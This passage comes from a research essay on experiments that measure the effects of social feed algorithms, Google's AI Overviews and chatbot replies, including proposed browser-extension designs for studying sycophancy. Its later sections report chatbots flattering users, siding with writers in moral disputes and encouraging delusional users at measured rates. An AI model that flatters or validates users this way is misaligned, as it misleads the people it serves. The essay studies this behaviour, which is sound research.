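Other researchers have replaced the whole algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The largest such experiment took place during the 2020 US election with the cooperation of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, randomly assigned consenting users to a chronological feed or the usual one for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

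People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, while Facebook users saw less uncivil content. But their affective polarisation, political knowledge and views on the issues did not change significantly.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises two related experiments. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither measurably affected polarisation. The primer also quotes Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated Meta's collaboration with the researchers. He judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

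Researchers have tested chronological feeds on X without the company's help. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* used a browser extension to give people the algorithmic and chronological timelines for a week each. During the algorithmic week, people loaded about 700 more posts and liked, shared or commented on about 20 more. They saw fewer links to news, but those links led to less extreme outlets and were less likely to match their own politics. People's trust in the news they saw was about the same with either timeline.

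In the first week of that audit, before the researchers changed anything, two-thirds of the posts that participants saw on their computers were outside both timelines, on pages such as individual profiles. The extension controlled only the home page, so its coverage, the share of a person's use that the software can reach and change, was well below 100% even without counting phone use.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

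The Meta experiment took people off an algorithm that they had already been using. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. X let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers paid people to stay on the assigned one rather than altering their pages. Some participants also ran an extension, but it only recorded posts.

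About 85% of participants reported mostly or always sticking to their assigned feed. The main results are intention-to-treat effects, which compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they stuck to it.

At the start, 24% of participants were using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several topics than those who stayed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21).

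When people who started on the algorithm switched it off, their index changed by +0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have changed by about −0.12. The difference is 0.14, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation based on whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began following them. Users who then return to the chronological feed still see those activists' posts, because that feed consists of posts from accounts they follow. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds ended up 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who stayed on the chronological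 feed.

This could also explain why the Meta experiment found so little. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced whom people followed and what they believed, three months without it might not undo that. The explanation is uncertain because people choose their own starting feed on X, so the two groups may differ in personality as well as experience. Random assignment makes comparisons fair only within each group.

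The same problem could arise with a chatbot. If Nadia's assistant has stored a month of notes about her quarrel, replacing its replies for a week would not remove what she already believes, and the assistant would still have the notes afterwards. An experiment that removes flattery for existing users might therefore show no effect even if flattery had changed their minds earlier.

### Why the experiments give different answers

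Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction, which agrees with the Meta results and seems to conflict with those of Piccardi and colleagues. But a change of algorithm alters many kinds of content at once. As a rough approximation,

effect of an algorithm = sum, over each kind of content, of (change in exposure × effect of that exposure)

Some effects of changing a feed may cancel out. According to Iyer, Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. If the first change made people warmer towards the other party and the second made them colder, the total effect could be near zero even though both changes mattered. Piccardi and colleagues changed one aspect of the feed and kept the rest nearly constant, which makes an effect easier to find.

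The researchers also tested for an effect where it was most likely. They excluded the 27% of candidate participants whose feeds contained too little politics, and they selected posts for the hostility they expected to influence people. Their estimate therefore applies to people who see a fair amount of political content during an election. The average user may see much less political content.

The outcomes also differed. Opinions about a recent event may be easier to shift than feelings about a party, which are often stable. Gauthier and colleagues found changes only in opinions about recent events, so if they had measured just feelings about parties, they would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect. This is a reason to ask Nadia, in a chatbot study, about her sister as well as her general outlook on family life.

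### What this implies about engagement tuning

None of these browser experiments isolates the effect of ranking posts for engagement. Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile posts, so any effect of X's engagement signals on the rest of the feed remained. A chronological feed removes the ranking, but on X it also removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Gauthier and colleagues also found that news organisations' posts were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed. A difference in the two feeds' effects could come from any of these changes.

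A sociotechnical audit could first measure how much engagement ranking increases hostile content, and then how the extra content affects people. There is some evidence of such an increase. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to other groups, compared with a chronological feed. Users reported that these posts made them feel worse.

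Hostile posts don't always get more engagement, however. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people liked 4.6% of the hostile political posts they viewed, 5.2% of other political posts and 4.3% of non-political ones. An algorithm that ranked posts only by likes would favour political posts over non-political ones, but it would not favour hostile political posts over other political posts. Real ranking systems also use other signals, such as replies, which may favour hostile posts more.

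The second part is no easier to estimate. Suppose an audit found that engagement ranking increases hostile posts by 23%. The trial that added posts suggests this would make people about 2.5 points colder towards the other party. The trial that removed them suggests only about 0.5 points, if the effect is proportional to the number of posts (2.11 × 23 ÷ 91). The first estimate is nearly five times the second, and neither accounts for the other ways engagement ranking changes a feed.

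A more direct test would give two groups feeds drawn from the same pool of posts and rank only one feed for engagement. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky that came closer to this, comparing an engagement-based feed with one designed to diversify what people saw. People with the diversified feed saw less toxic and morally outraged content, judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, and reported enjoying Bluesky more after the election. The engagement-based feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

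Even there, the alternative feed had a different aim, so some of the benefit may have come from the added variety rather than from removing engagement ranking.

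## Removing AI answers from search results

Since 2024, Google has shown AI-generated summaries (AI Overviews) on many search results pages. Someone who searches for the cost of residential care may see a paragraph of figures before any links to websites. A browser extension can remove the summary without changing the rest of the page. Removing summaries is a simpler experiment than the feed experiments because some participants see the summaries and others don't.

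*Out of Site* (2019), a paper on software for online boycotts, describes a small study in which an extension silently removed Wikipedia links from Google's results. In many cases, the quality of the results dropped substantially. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen similarly removed AI Overviews, using random assignment and many more people.

### How the experiment worked

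The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific in January 2026. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension checked their browsing history for the previous 20 days and screened out anyone who had visited few websites or rarely used Google, since some people on Prolific use their computers mainly for paid surveys. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 ended up in the study. The researchers also excluded 19 people whom Google paid to rate search results, because they were unlikely to search like ordinary users.

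For two weeks, each person had one of three versions of Google on their computer:

- 396 people had the normal results page, with AI Overviews whenever Google supplied them.
- 374 people had the same page with the overviews hidden.
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched.

When the extension hid an overview, it moved the other results up to fill the space. Pages loaded in about two seconds with or without the overviews. In the final survey, over 95% of people in each of the first two groups said they had noticed no change or were unsure. The unsure participants' comments gave no sign that they had guessed what was missing, so few participants are likely to have adjusted their behaviour to suit the researchers.

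The extension also worked in incognito windows, which Intervenr did not cover. It did not work on phones, so people in the hidden group could still see overviews on theirs.

### Comparing the same kinds of search

AI Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches, and those searches differ from the rest. Nadia might get an overview when she asks about care costs, but not when she types her bank's name to find its website. Comparing searches with and without overviews would therefore mix the effect of the overview with the effect of these differences.

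To avoid this, the extension recorded when it had an overview to remove. The researchers could then compare searches that showed an overview in the control group with searches that would have shown one in the hidden group. The other searches served as a check, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. In those searches, people clicked through to websites 0.63 times per search in the control group and 0.66 times in the hidden group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

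One weakness is that the researchers randomly assigned people rather than individual searches. If seeing overviews changed what people searched for next, the two sets of searches would no longer be equivalent. A similar share of searches triggered an overview in the two groups (43% and 41%), which is reassuring, but the searches could still have differed in other ways.

### The effect on clicks

Agarwal and Sen published a first version of their results in April 2026 and revised it in June. In the revision, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, overviews reduced clicks on unpaid links to other websites by 39.8%, compared with 38% in the April version. People clicked these links 0.37 times per search when an overview appeared and 0.62 times when the extension hid it. They clicked none in 73% of searches with overviews and 54% of searches without them.

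The 39.8% applies only to searches that trigger an overview. The effect on all searches depends on how common those are:

clicks per search = (share with an overview × clicks on those) + (share without × clicks on those)

With the April figures, this gives 0.43 × 0.38 + 0.57 × 0.63 = 0.52 for the control group. The same calculation gives 0.64 for the hidden group, so overviews reduced clicks across all searches by about a fifth. If Google shows overviews on more searches, the total loss will grow even if the effect on each search with an overview stays the same.

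Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Hiding one there increased clicks by 88%, while hiding one further down made no difference. This doesn't prove that moving overviews down would restore the clicks, because Google chooses the position and may place overviews lower for some kinds of question.

Google has argued that overviews mostly eliminate visits that people quickly abandon. If so, the hidden group's visits should have been worse on average, because they included the visits that overviews normally prevent. But Search Engine Journal reports that in both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. This comparison understates any difference in quality between the extra visits and ordinary ones, because the extra clicks were only about 40% of the hidden group's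 clicks on these searches. A ten-point difference would appear as a four-point difference between the groups.

Clicks on advertisements did not change measurably, but people made only about two ad clicks per hundred affected searches, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. The reported finding of no effect on how often people search is also uncertain. In the April version, the control group made an average of 98 searches in two weeks and the hidden group made about five fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 22 fewer to 12 more. Overviews might therefore encourage a fair amount of extra searching. People in the hidden group still made about 7.6 more clicks on affected searches over the two weeks than those in the control group, who averaged 16.

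In an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, the researchers explain that about 60% of participants kept the extension after the two weeks, and that it then swapped the control group with the group whose overviews had been hidden. Clicks again rose when overviews disappeared. This makes it less likely that a chance difference between the original groups caused the result, though the participants who stayed were self-selected.

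The results apply to Google as it was in early 2026. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* (2026), an article by a search-marketing company, reports that in August Google began expanding some overviews automatically, which pushes the links further down. That design may have a larger effect, but this experiment didn't test it.

### Did people miss the overviews?

Participants with and without overviews gave almost identical ratings, averaging about 4 out of 5, for satisfaction with Google, the quality of information and the ease of finding it.

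This suggests people didn't greatly miss the feature, but it doesn't show the feature was useless. In the interview, Agarwal points out that people may have forgotten a small convenience by the time they answered a survey two weeks later. Nadia could save ten seconds on every search and still give Google the same rating. Participants in the hidden group may also have been thinking partly of searches on their phones, where the overviews still appeared.

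Public debate has been less cautious. In 2025, a US judge refused to make Google offer publishers an opt-out from its AI features, citing a lack of evidence. Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the experiment now provides that evidence for regulators elsewhere. According to the article's headline, overviews "give users nothing", but three survey ratings cannot support a claim that strong.

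### Why the AI Mode results are weaker

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group, and rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on the five-point scale. These large differences are harder to interpret because many participants uninstalled or bypassed the extension. Some installed another extension that forced Google to show a plain list of links, which the researchers counted as dropping out.

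Because people left the AI Mode group much faster than the other groups, those who remained were no longer comparable with the control group. The people who most disliked AI Mode probably left, so average satisfaction among everyone assigned to it may have been even lower than the survey found.

The measured fall in clicks could be too large or too small. Those who stayed may have been unusually content to read a chatbot's answer without visiting a website, which would exaggerate the fall. But the researchers also counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search and added up all its clicks, which would make the fall look smaller. They treat this part of the study as exploratory for these reasons.

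Forcing people to use a chatbot also differs from offering them one. The extension sent Nadia to AI Mode even when she only wanted her bank's website. Her annoyance would be an effect of the treatment, but it would be poor evidence of how she would rate AI Mode if she had chosen it.

A second experiment supports the broad conclusion. In an August 2026 paper, Wang, Gleason and colleagues concluded that AI in search reduces visits to publishers without improving users' experience (discussed in Lazuk, 2026, *Examining New Research*).

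### The registered plan

For *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), Agarwal and Sen registered their plan the day before recruitment began. Registration makes it harder to measure many outcomes and then present only those that showed an effect as the main results.

The researchers planned for about 1,500 people, but the study included 1,065. The shortfall matters little for the results on clicks, because they had calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points.

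The plan's four main outcomes were clicks, time on the search page, scrolling, and time on the websites people visited. The April version reported clicks in detail, with more on scrolling and time to follow. The June revision added time on websites, but neither its abstract nor PPC Land's long account gives a result for scrolling or time on the search page. Those two measures could help show whether people read an overview or just stopped looking.

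The click result is the strongest because it was both planned and large. Satisfaction was a secondary outcome in the plan, and search frequency was not on the public list. The plan included tests of whether the effect varied with age and trust in AI, but it did not mention comfort with AI tools. The April version reports a significantly larger effect among people who were more comfortable with these tools, but this result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

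### Watching people without changing the page

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 without altering what they saw. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

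Unlike a sample of Chrome users from Prolific, the panel was designed to represent American adults. It also gives a better estimate of how common overviews were among ordinary users at the time, when they appeared in 18% of searches. But it can't establish that overviews caused people to click less. Although the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of each search, a question with a short factual answer may lead to fewer clicks with or without an overview. They also collected the results pages in April, after the searches took place, so some pages may have gained or lost an overview by then.

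Within Agarwal and Sen's control group, people made 40% fewer clicks on searches with an overview than on searches without one. The experimental estimate in the same version was 38%. Despite the first problem, a simple comparison would therefore have given nearly the right answer for clicks, but nobody could have known this without the group whose overviews were hidden.

### The Washington Post's own experiment

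A publisher can also randomise what its own search page shows. Before launching an AI search tool, *The Washington Post* showed some readers an AI answer above the usual results from its archive and others only the usual results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 37,561 readers over 38 days in 2024.

Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall (1.29 × 0.82 = 1.06). On Google, Agarwal and Sen found no clear change in searching that would offset the lost clicks. The two results don't conflict, because a reader who searches the *Post*'s archive again is still likely to open a *Post* article, while another Google search may lead her to any site or to none.

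This experiment was much larger than the browser study and did not depend on volunteers willing to install software, but the researchers had to rely on a test that the company had designed and run. The *Post* assigned readers to groups by browser cookie, so someone who cleared her cookies could have returned as a new reader in the other group. The groups also differed slightly before their first search, by more than chance would explain, though adjusting for this barely changed the results.

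Lee and colleagues report that readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information, but they counted every answer displayed on the page as consumed, whether or not anyone read it. They acknowledge that their records show what information readers received, not how much readers understood.

### From clicks to beliefs

None of these studies measured what people came to believe about the subjects they searched for. Suppose an overview gives Nadia a figure for care costs that is far too low. The extension can record that she didn't click on a website, but not whether she believed the figure or planned her mother's care around it.

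Such errors are a realistic worry. Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Hu and colleagues of searches about baby care and pregnancy, in which AI overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. People who click on fewer links may be less likely to discover a mistake, but they may also avoid websites that are even less accurate. To find out, researchers could ask people in both groups factual questions about topics they had recently searched for. Agarwal and Sen's closest measures were trust in AI-generated information and comfort with AI tools, neither of which differed meaningfully between the groups after two weeks.

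Beliefs may also take longer to change back than clicks do. People can start clicking on links again as soon as the overview disappears, but they may still remember a wrong figure they read in it. Similarly, in the experiment on X's algorithm, switching the algorithm on changed some political opinions, but switching it off did not change them back.

Even with good measures of belief, hiding overviews would only compare having the feature with not having it. If Nadia's beliefs changed, the cause could be the overview's errors, its confident tone or its place at the top of the page. The experiment wouldn't show how a differently tuned overview would have affected her. Removing answers also works poorly for a chatbot because, unlike a search page, it has little else to show.

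## Replacing a chatbot's replies

Researchers can't exchange chatbot replies between users the way Lam and colleagues exchanged advertisements. An advertisement still works when a different user sees it, but a chatbot's reply answers one person's message. If a user asks whether to call her sister and gets a reply to someone else's question about a recipe, she will assume the chatbot is broken. The replacement must therefore answer what the user has just written and be ready within seconds.

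Researchers could produce a replacement reply in four ways: send the participant's message to another model, rewrite the chatbot's own reply, add an instruction to the message before the company receives it, or generate a reply using another participant's stored profile. All four are proposals. As of December 2026, no completed randomised trial appears to have altered the replies inside a commercial chatbot. Trials such as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used chatbots that the researchers ran themselves.

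### What existing extensions can do

The closest field study is probably *GPTFootprint* (2025), in which participants used ChatGPT for seven days with an extension that added a side panel about ChatGPT's environmental impact. The extension did not change the replies. The Behavioral Research Innovation Center's *Web Usage Study Extension*, which had eight users and was last updated in March 2026, delivers an "AI-related browsing intervention" to enrolled participants, but its public listing has no description of what it changes.

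Several groups have recorded chatbot conversations, which is easier than changing them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a Chrome extension called BITE that detects chatbot conversations on topics such as travel, job applications and relationships, then prompts users to rate them. It captured 182 conversations from eight people in two weeks. In *Join the study*, Northeastern University invites people to install an extension that copies their ChatGPT and Gemini pages for ten days.

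*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected 206 reports from 26 students over two weeks. Students pasted ChatGPT's link for sharing a conversation into an extension, which doesn't read the chat page itself, and the researchers retrieved the transcript from the link. They lost 12 transcripts because the links had stopped working. The pilot is good evidence that people will share their conversations, but weaker evidence that software can capture them automatically.

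### Sending the prompt to another model

In this design, Nadia types her question into ChatGPT as usual. The extension intercepts it before the page sends it and forwards it, with the earlier conversation, to the researchers' server. The server passes both to a different model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send text to a model and get a reply. The extension then displays that reply in ChatGPT's normal layout.

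The conversation stays coherent because the researchers' server stores all of it exactly as Nadia saw it. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Reddit. Its extension replaces posts on the page and stores participants' votes and comments on those posts only in the browser and on the study's server, so Reddit never receives them.

However, if the control group kept ChatGPT's replies and the treatment group got another model's, the replies would differ in more than flattery. It would be better to give both groups replies from the same outside model and instruct it to flatter only the treatment group. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind in the researchers' own chat window. One version of the chatbot was extra sycophantic. The other was prompted to match the style and sycophancy of products like ChatGPT, and the researchers then checked how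 well it matched.

That comparison is clean, but neither group would be using the real ChatGPT. Nadia would also lose ChatGPT's memory, web search and file uploads unless the researchers rebuilt them.

### Why the same model behaves differently in a product

Researchers might hope to avoid this problem by calling the company's own model through its API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested that idea. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, both through the websites and through the closest matching APIs. (Their software is also evidence that a program can read replies from all three websites.)

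The APIs scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than the websites across nine tests. The gap was much larger on sycophancy, which the researchers tested with pairs of stories about personal conflicts. The second story in each pair reversed the writer's moral position, and a system that sided with the writer both times counted as sycophantic. This happened in about 21% of pairs through the APIs and 33% on the websites. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 27% and 56%.

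The researchers had turned off memory and used a fresh chat for every question, so personalisation can't explain the gap. Companies also add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to chats on their websites. Adding publicly circulated copies of these prompts to the API requests barely reduced the average gap in either direction, from 6.5 points to 6.4 for the five systems with available prompts. The researchers couldn't confirm that each website and its API ran exactly the same model, so some of the gap may come from different models with the same name. For an output swap, the API's reply would be a poor copy of what the website would have given Nadia, whatever the cause of the gap.

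The direction of the gap between website and API seems to depend on the model and the test, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that websites are always more sycophantic. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusions. On a measure that combined flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. Each version had only 14 conversations, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

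An API model can also change during a trial. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results for GPT-5 with another group's August results for the same prompts and API name. In August, bad behaviours outnumbered good ones by about ten to one, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. A two-month trial that began in August would have started with one treatment and finished with nearly the opposite one. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a dated version of a model or one they run on their own machines.

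### Rewriting the original reply

A rewrite keeps more of the real product. ChatGPT receives Nadia's question and answers with all its usual features. The extension hides the answer and asks a second model to remove any flattery from it and keep everything else. Nadia sees only the edited version.

*PARROT Mode*, an extension in the Chrome Web Store, already does a simple form of this on the ChatGPT and Claude websites. It removes language that makes a chatbot sound human, for example by changing "I think" to "Model suggests". It also replaces "I'm not sure" with wording about the model's limited data. Style edits like this can easily change the meaning, because a chatbot's uncertainty doesn't come from a lack of data when a user asks whether to forgive her sister.

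Flattery is often part of the advice itself. If ChatGPT tells Nadia that she is brave and should stop calling her sister, deleting "brave" leaves the advice unchanged. To remove the agreement with Nadia, the model rewriting the reply would have to add the sister's side of the story, which the original may not have mentioned, and it would then be giving advice of its own.

Rewriting works better when researchers control the whole conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes an audit that uses simulated users and rewrites single messages partway through a conversation to test how they affect the rest of it. When rewriting a user's message, the model had instructions to make the user calmer but keep the same vocabulary and tone. In a commercial product, researchers can change what a participant reads but not the copy on the company's server.

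### A conversation with two histories

Suppose Nadia asks whether she was wrong to ignore her sister's calls. ChatGPT replies that she was right to protect herself, and suggests that she either wait for an apology or send a message setting limits. The rewriter makes this reply more balanced before Nadia sees it. She reads that both sisters sound exhausted, and that she could either ask what her sister can manage or send a message offering to split the weekends. OpenAI's server still stores the original reply.

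Nadia then writes that she hadn't thought of that, and that her sister does work nights. ChatGPT's model receives this as a response to its own advice that she protect herself, and may reply that working nights is no excuse for failing to apologise. The rewriter has to turn that reply into one that makes sense in a conversation where nobody has mentioned an apology.

In her third message, Nadia asks for a draft of the second option. ChatGPT drafts a message setting limits, but she expects an offer to split the weekends. The rewriter can either show her this draft or write the one she expects from scratch. If it writes a new one, the researchers are effectively running their own chatbot, and ChatGPT's reply contributes almost nothing.

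This confusion is the main fault of rewriting, and it biases the experiment because it affects mainly the treatment group. If Nadia ended the month trusting the assistant less, the cause might be the missing flattery or the muddled conversations. ChatGPT's model also continues from its original, flattering replies, so the rewriter may have more flattery to remove as the conversation goes on. These problems are rare with small changes of wording but common when the rewriter changes the advice, which probably matters most to Nadia's beliefs.

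### Possible repairs

The extension could attach a note to Nadia's next message, telling the model what she actually read. The model could then follow the conversation as she saw it, but the notes would make the conversation longer with every turn, and the model may comment on the strange note. The company's server would also store both versions of the reply.

Alternatively, the researchers could move the conversation to their own server after the first rewrite, much as *Outer Limits* does with comments on Reddit. Nadia's conversation would then be consistent, but she would be talking to a model through an API, so the differences between APIs and products would matter again.

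The neatest fix would be to edit the stored conversation. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) explores editable conversation histories as a way to stop unwanted earlier text from influencing later replies. Researchers can make histories editable in a chatbot they run, but a commercial chatbot would need a feature for changing the assistant's past replies.

Researchers could also have the extension request several replies from ChatGPT and show Nadia the least flattering. If the site then continued from that reply, ChatGPT's record of the conversation would match what she had read. This would be slow and use up her message allowance, and it would fail whenever ChatGPT took her side in every reply. Limiting the study to single questions would avoid the mismatch but exclude the long conversations in which an assistant may have the most influence.

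### Sham rewrites and quality checks

Even a perfect rewriter adds delay and changes the style of a reply. A sham rewrite gives the control group the same side effects. The second model rewords each control reply, with instructions to leave the flattery and advice as they are. If the effects simply add together, then

rewritten − untouched = effect of removing flattery + effect of rewriting

rewritten − sham = effect of removing flattery

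A third group with untouched replies would show whether rewriting has an effect of its own. Sham rewrites don't solve the problem of two histories, though. They preserve the advice, so users' follow-up messages in control conversations still fit the history ChatGPT's model receives, while those in treatment conversations may not.

The sham also has to be about as intrusive as the real rewrite. Before the trial, researchers could ask raters to score a mixture of unlabelled original, rewritten and sham replies for flattery, warmth, clarity and length. Ideally, the real rewrites would differ from the shams only in flattery.

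One rater per reply isn't enough. When two people graded the same replies for Kirgis and colleagues, their scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model can help grade large numbers of replies. Jain and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge sycophancy, and in a comparison on 300 replies it agreed with the majority view of three people 81.5% of the time. That is adequate for comparing large groups of replies but not for deciding whether a particular reply is safe to show.

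Accuracy needs a separate check, because a fluent rewrite can omit a warning or change a dose. Software can compare the names, numbers and dates in the two versions and show the original if they don't match. People should still read a random sample for subtler mistakes. The extension should not change replies about a crisis.

A pilot can also test whether users notice the replacement. *Perception of browser extension*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes an experiment on how people perceive an extension that may alter Facebook. Participants install it without specific information about what it does, then use the site normally for five minutes. A similar pilot could ask chatbot users whether the replies seemed slow, odd or unlike the ones they usually get.

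### Adding an instruction to the prompt

The extension can edit the request instead of the reply. When Nadia presses send, it adds an instruction to avoid flattery and consider the other person's side. ChatGPT then writes the reply with its own model, memory and tools, and Nadia reads it unchanged. The replies stored on the server therefore match the ones she sees.

*Deglaze Me* (Delwiche) describes a working browser extension that adds an instruction to every ChatGPT message to suppress flattery and questions that encourage users to keep chatting. The instruction doesn't appear in the chat history on the page. The extension shows that changing replies this way is technically feasible, but it isn't evidence about how the change affects people.

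The extension changes the input to the company's model, so strictly speaking this is not an output swap. It tests what happens when users ask an existing assistant to flatter them less. An assistant trained without signals of approval might behave quite differently. The instruction might also make ChatGPT quarrelsome, or lose its effect in a long conversation. Researchers should therefore begin with an algorithm audit that measures how much the instruction reduces sycophancy over many turns and whether it changes anything else. The control group should get an instruction of the same length about something harmless, such as spelling.

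Adding a fixed instruction is safer than letting a model rephrase Nadia's question. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) used models to rewrite users' prompts from real conversations that had gone badly. The new replies were consistently better, but the rewritten prompts included assumptions about what the users wanted. In a study of flattery, better answers to a slightly different question would be a second treatment alongside the change in flattery.

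Some control participants may already be giving ChatGPT similar instructions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 8% of the Reddit discussions it analysed concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. Control participants who use them would make the two groups more alike, so the effect would look smaller. Researchers can ask about such instructions before assigning people to groups.

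The company's server stores the added sentence as part of Nadia's message. If ChatGPT's memory feature records that she prefers blunt advice, the treatment could continue on her phone and after the study ends. She might also open the same conversation on her phone and find a sentence she never wrote. Turning memory off would prevent some of this, but would also remove a feature that may contribute to the flattery.

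### Borrowing another user's profile

The closest equivalent to swapping advertisements is to answer Nadia's question as if Owen had asked it. Before the study, software summarises each participant's past conversations in a profile. When Nadia asks about her sister, the researchers' server sends her question and Owen's profile to a model, and the extension displays the reply. In the control group, the same model receives each participant's own profile. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but Jain and colleagues have tested how profiles change replies.

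The 38 students in their two-week study asked an average of 90 questions each on a website running GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers then took ten stories from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and asked five models for advice on them. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the writer had done anything wrong.

With no information about the user, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The increases reported earlier for memory profiles are in percentage points, so Gemini's rate with a profile would be roughly 75%. Full conversation histories had much smaller effects on the same models: 12 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. For Llama 4 Scout, conversation histories raised the rate by 25 points, while profiles made no significant difference.

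The researchers also gave the models conversations written by ChatGPT that contained nothing about any participant. Sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini, so extra text can increase sycophancy even when it isn't personal. This is a reason to give Owen's profile to Nadia instead of giving her no profile, since both groups would then get a similar amount of text.

However, exchanging profiles shares a weakness with exchanging advertisements. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may increase sycophancy more than the information about the user does. Owen's profile would come with the same instruction, so the model might flatter Nadia just as much, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the instruction's effect. Adding a third group with neither a profile nor the instruction could reveal it.

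The study measured how the models changed but didn't test whether their advice affected anyone. Participants rated explanations of political topics, half of which the model generated using the participant's conversation history. The history brought explanations closer to the participant's views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could correctly infer those views. Swapping profiles might therefore have little effect for people whose conversations reveal little about them.

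Owen's profile would also cause mistakes. The model might refer to Owen's wife as Nadia's or suggest that Nadia go fishing with her sister, which would alert her to the swap and expose Owen's private life. Researchers could remove identifying details, but those are part of what makes a profile personal. Pairing people in similar circumstances would make the replies more plausible but weaken the contrast.

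Even the control group's replies would only approximate those of the real product. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), 800 people pasted set questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the chatbots named Tesla 35% of the time, compared with 93% when the researchers sent the question through an API without any personal information. Adding invented user profiles made the API's recommendations at least as varied as those from real accounts, but each person might still get a different reply from the one their own account would have given.

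### Streaming and delay

Chatbots usually display a reply while they are still writing it. A rewriter needs all or much of the reply before it can start. If ChatGPT takes eight seconds to finish and the rewriter takes six, Nadia waits 14 seconds for text that would normally begin almost at once. The extension can then imitate the usual word-by-word display, but this doesn't shorten the wait. Rewriting each sentence as it arrives would be faster, but the rewriter might edit the start of an argument before the rest has arrived.

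Jain and colleagues tried to limit delays even on their own website. They chose a fast model, displayed its replies as it wrote them, and ended any request that took more than a minute. Participants still received 97 error messages, partly because long technical questions timed out.

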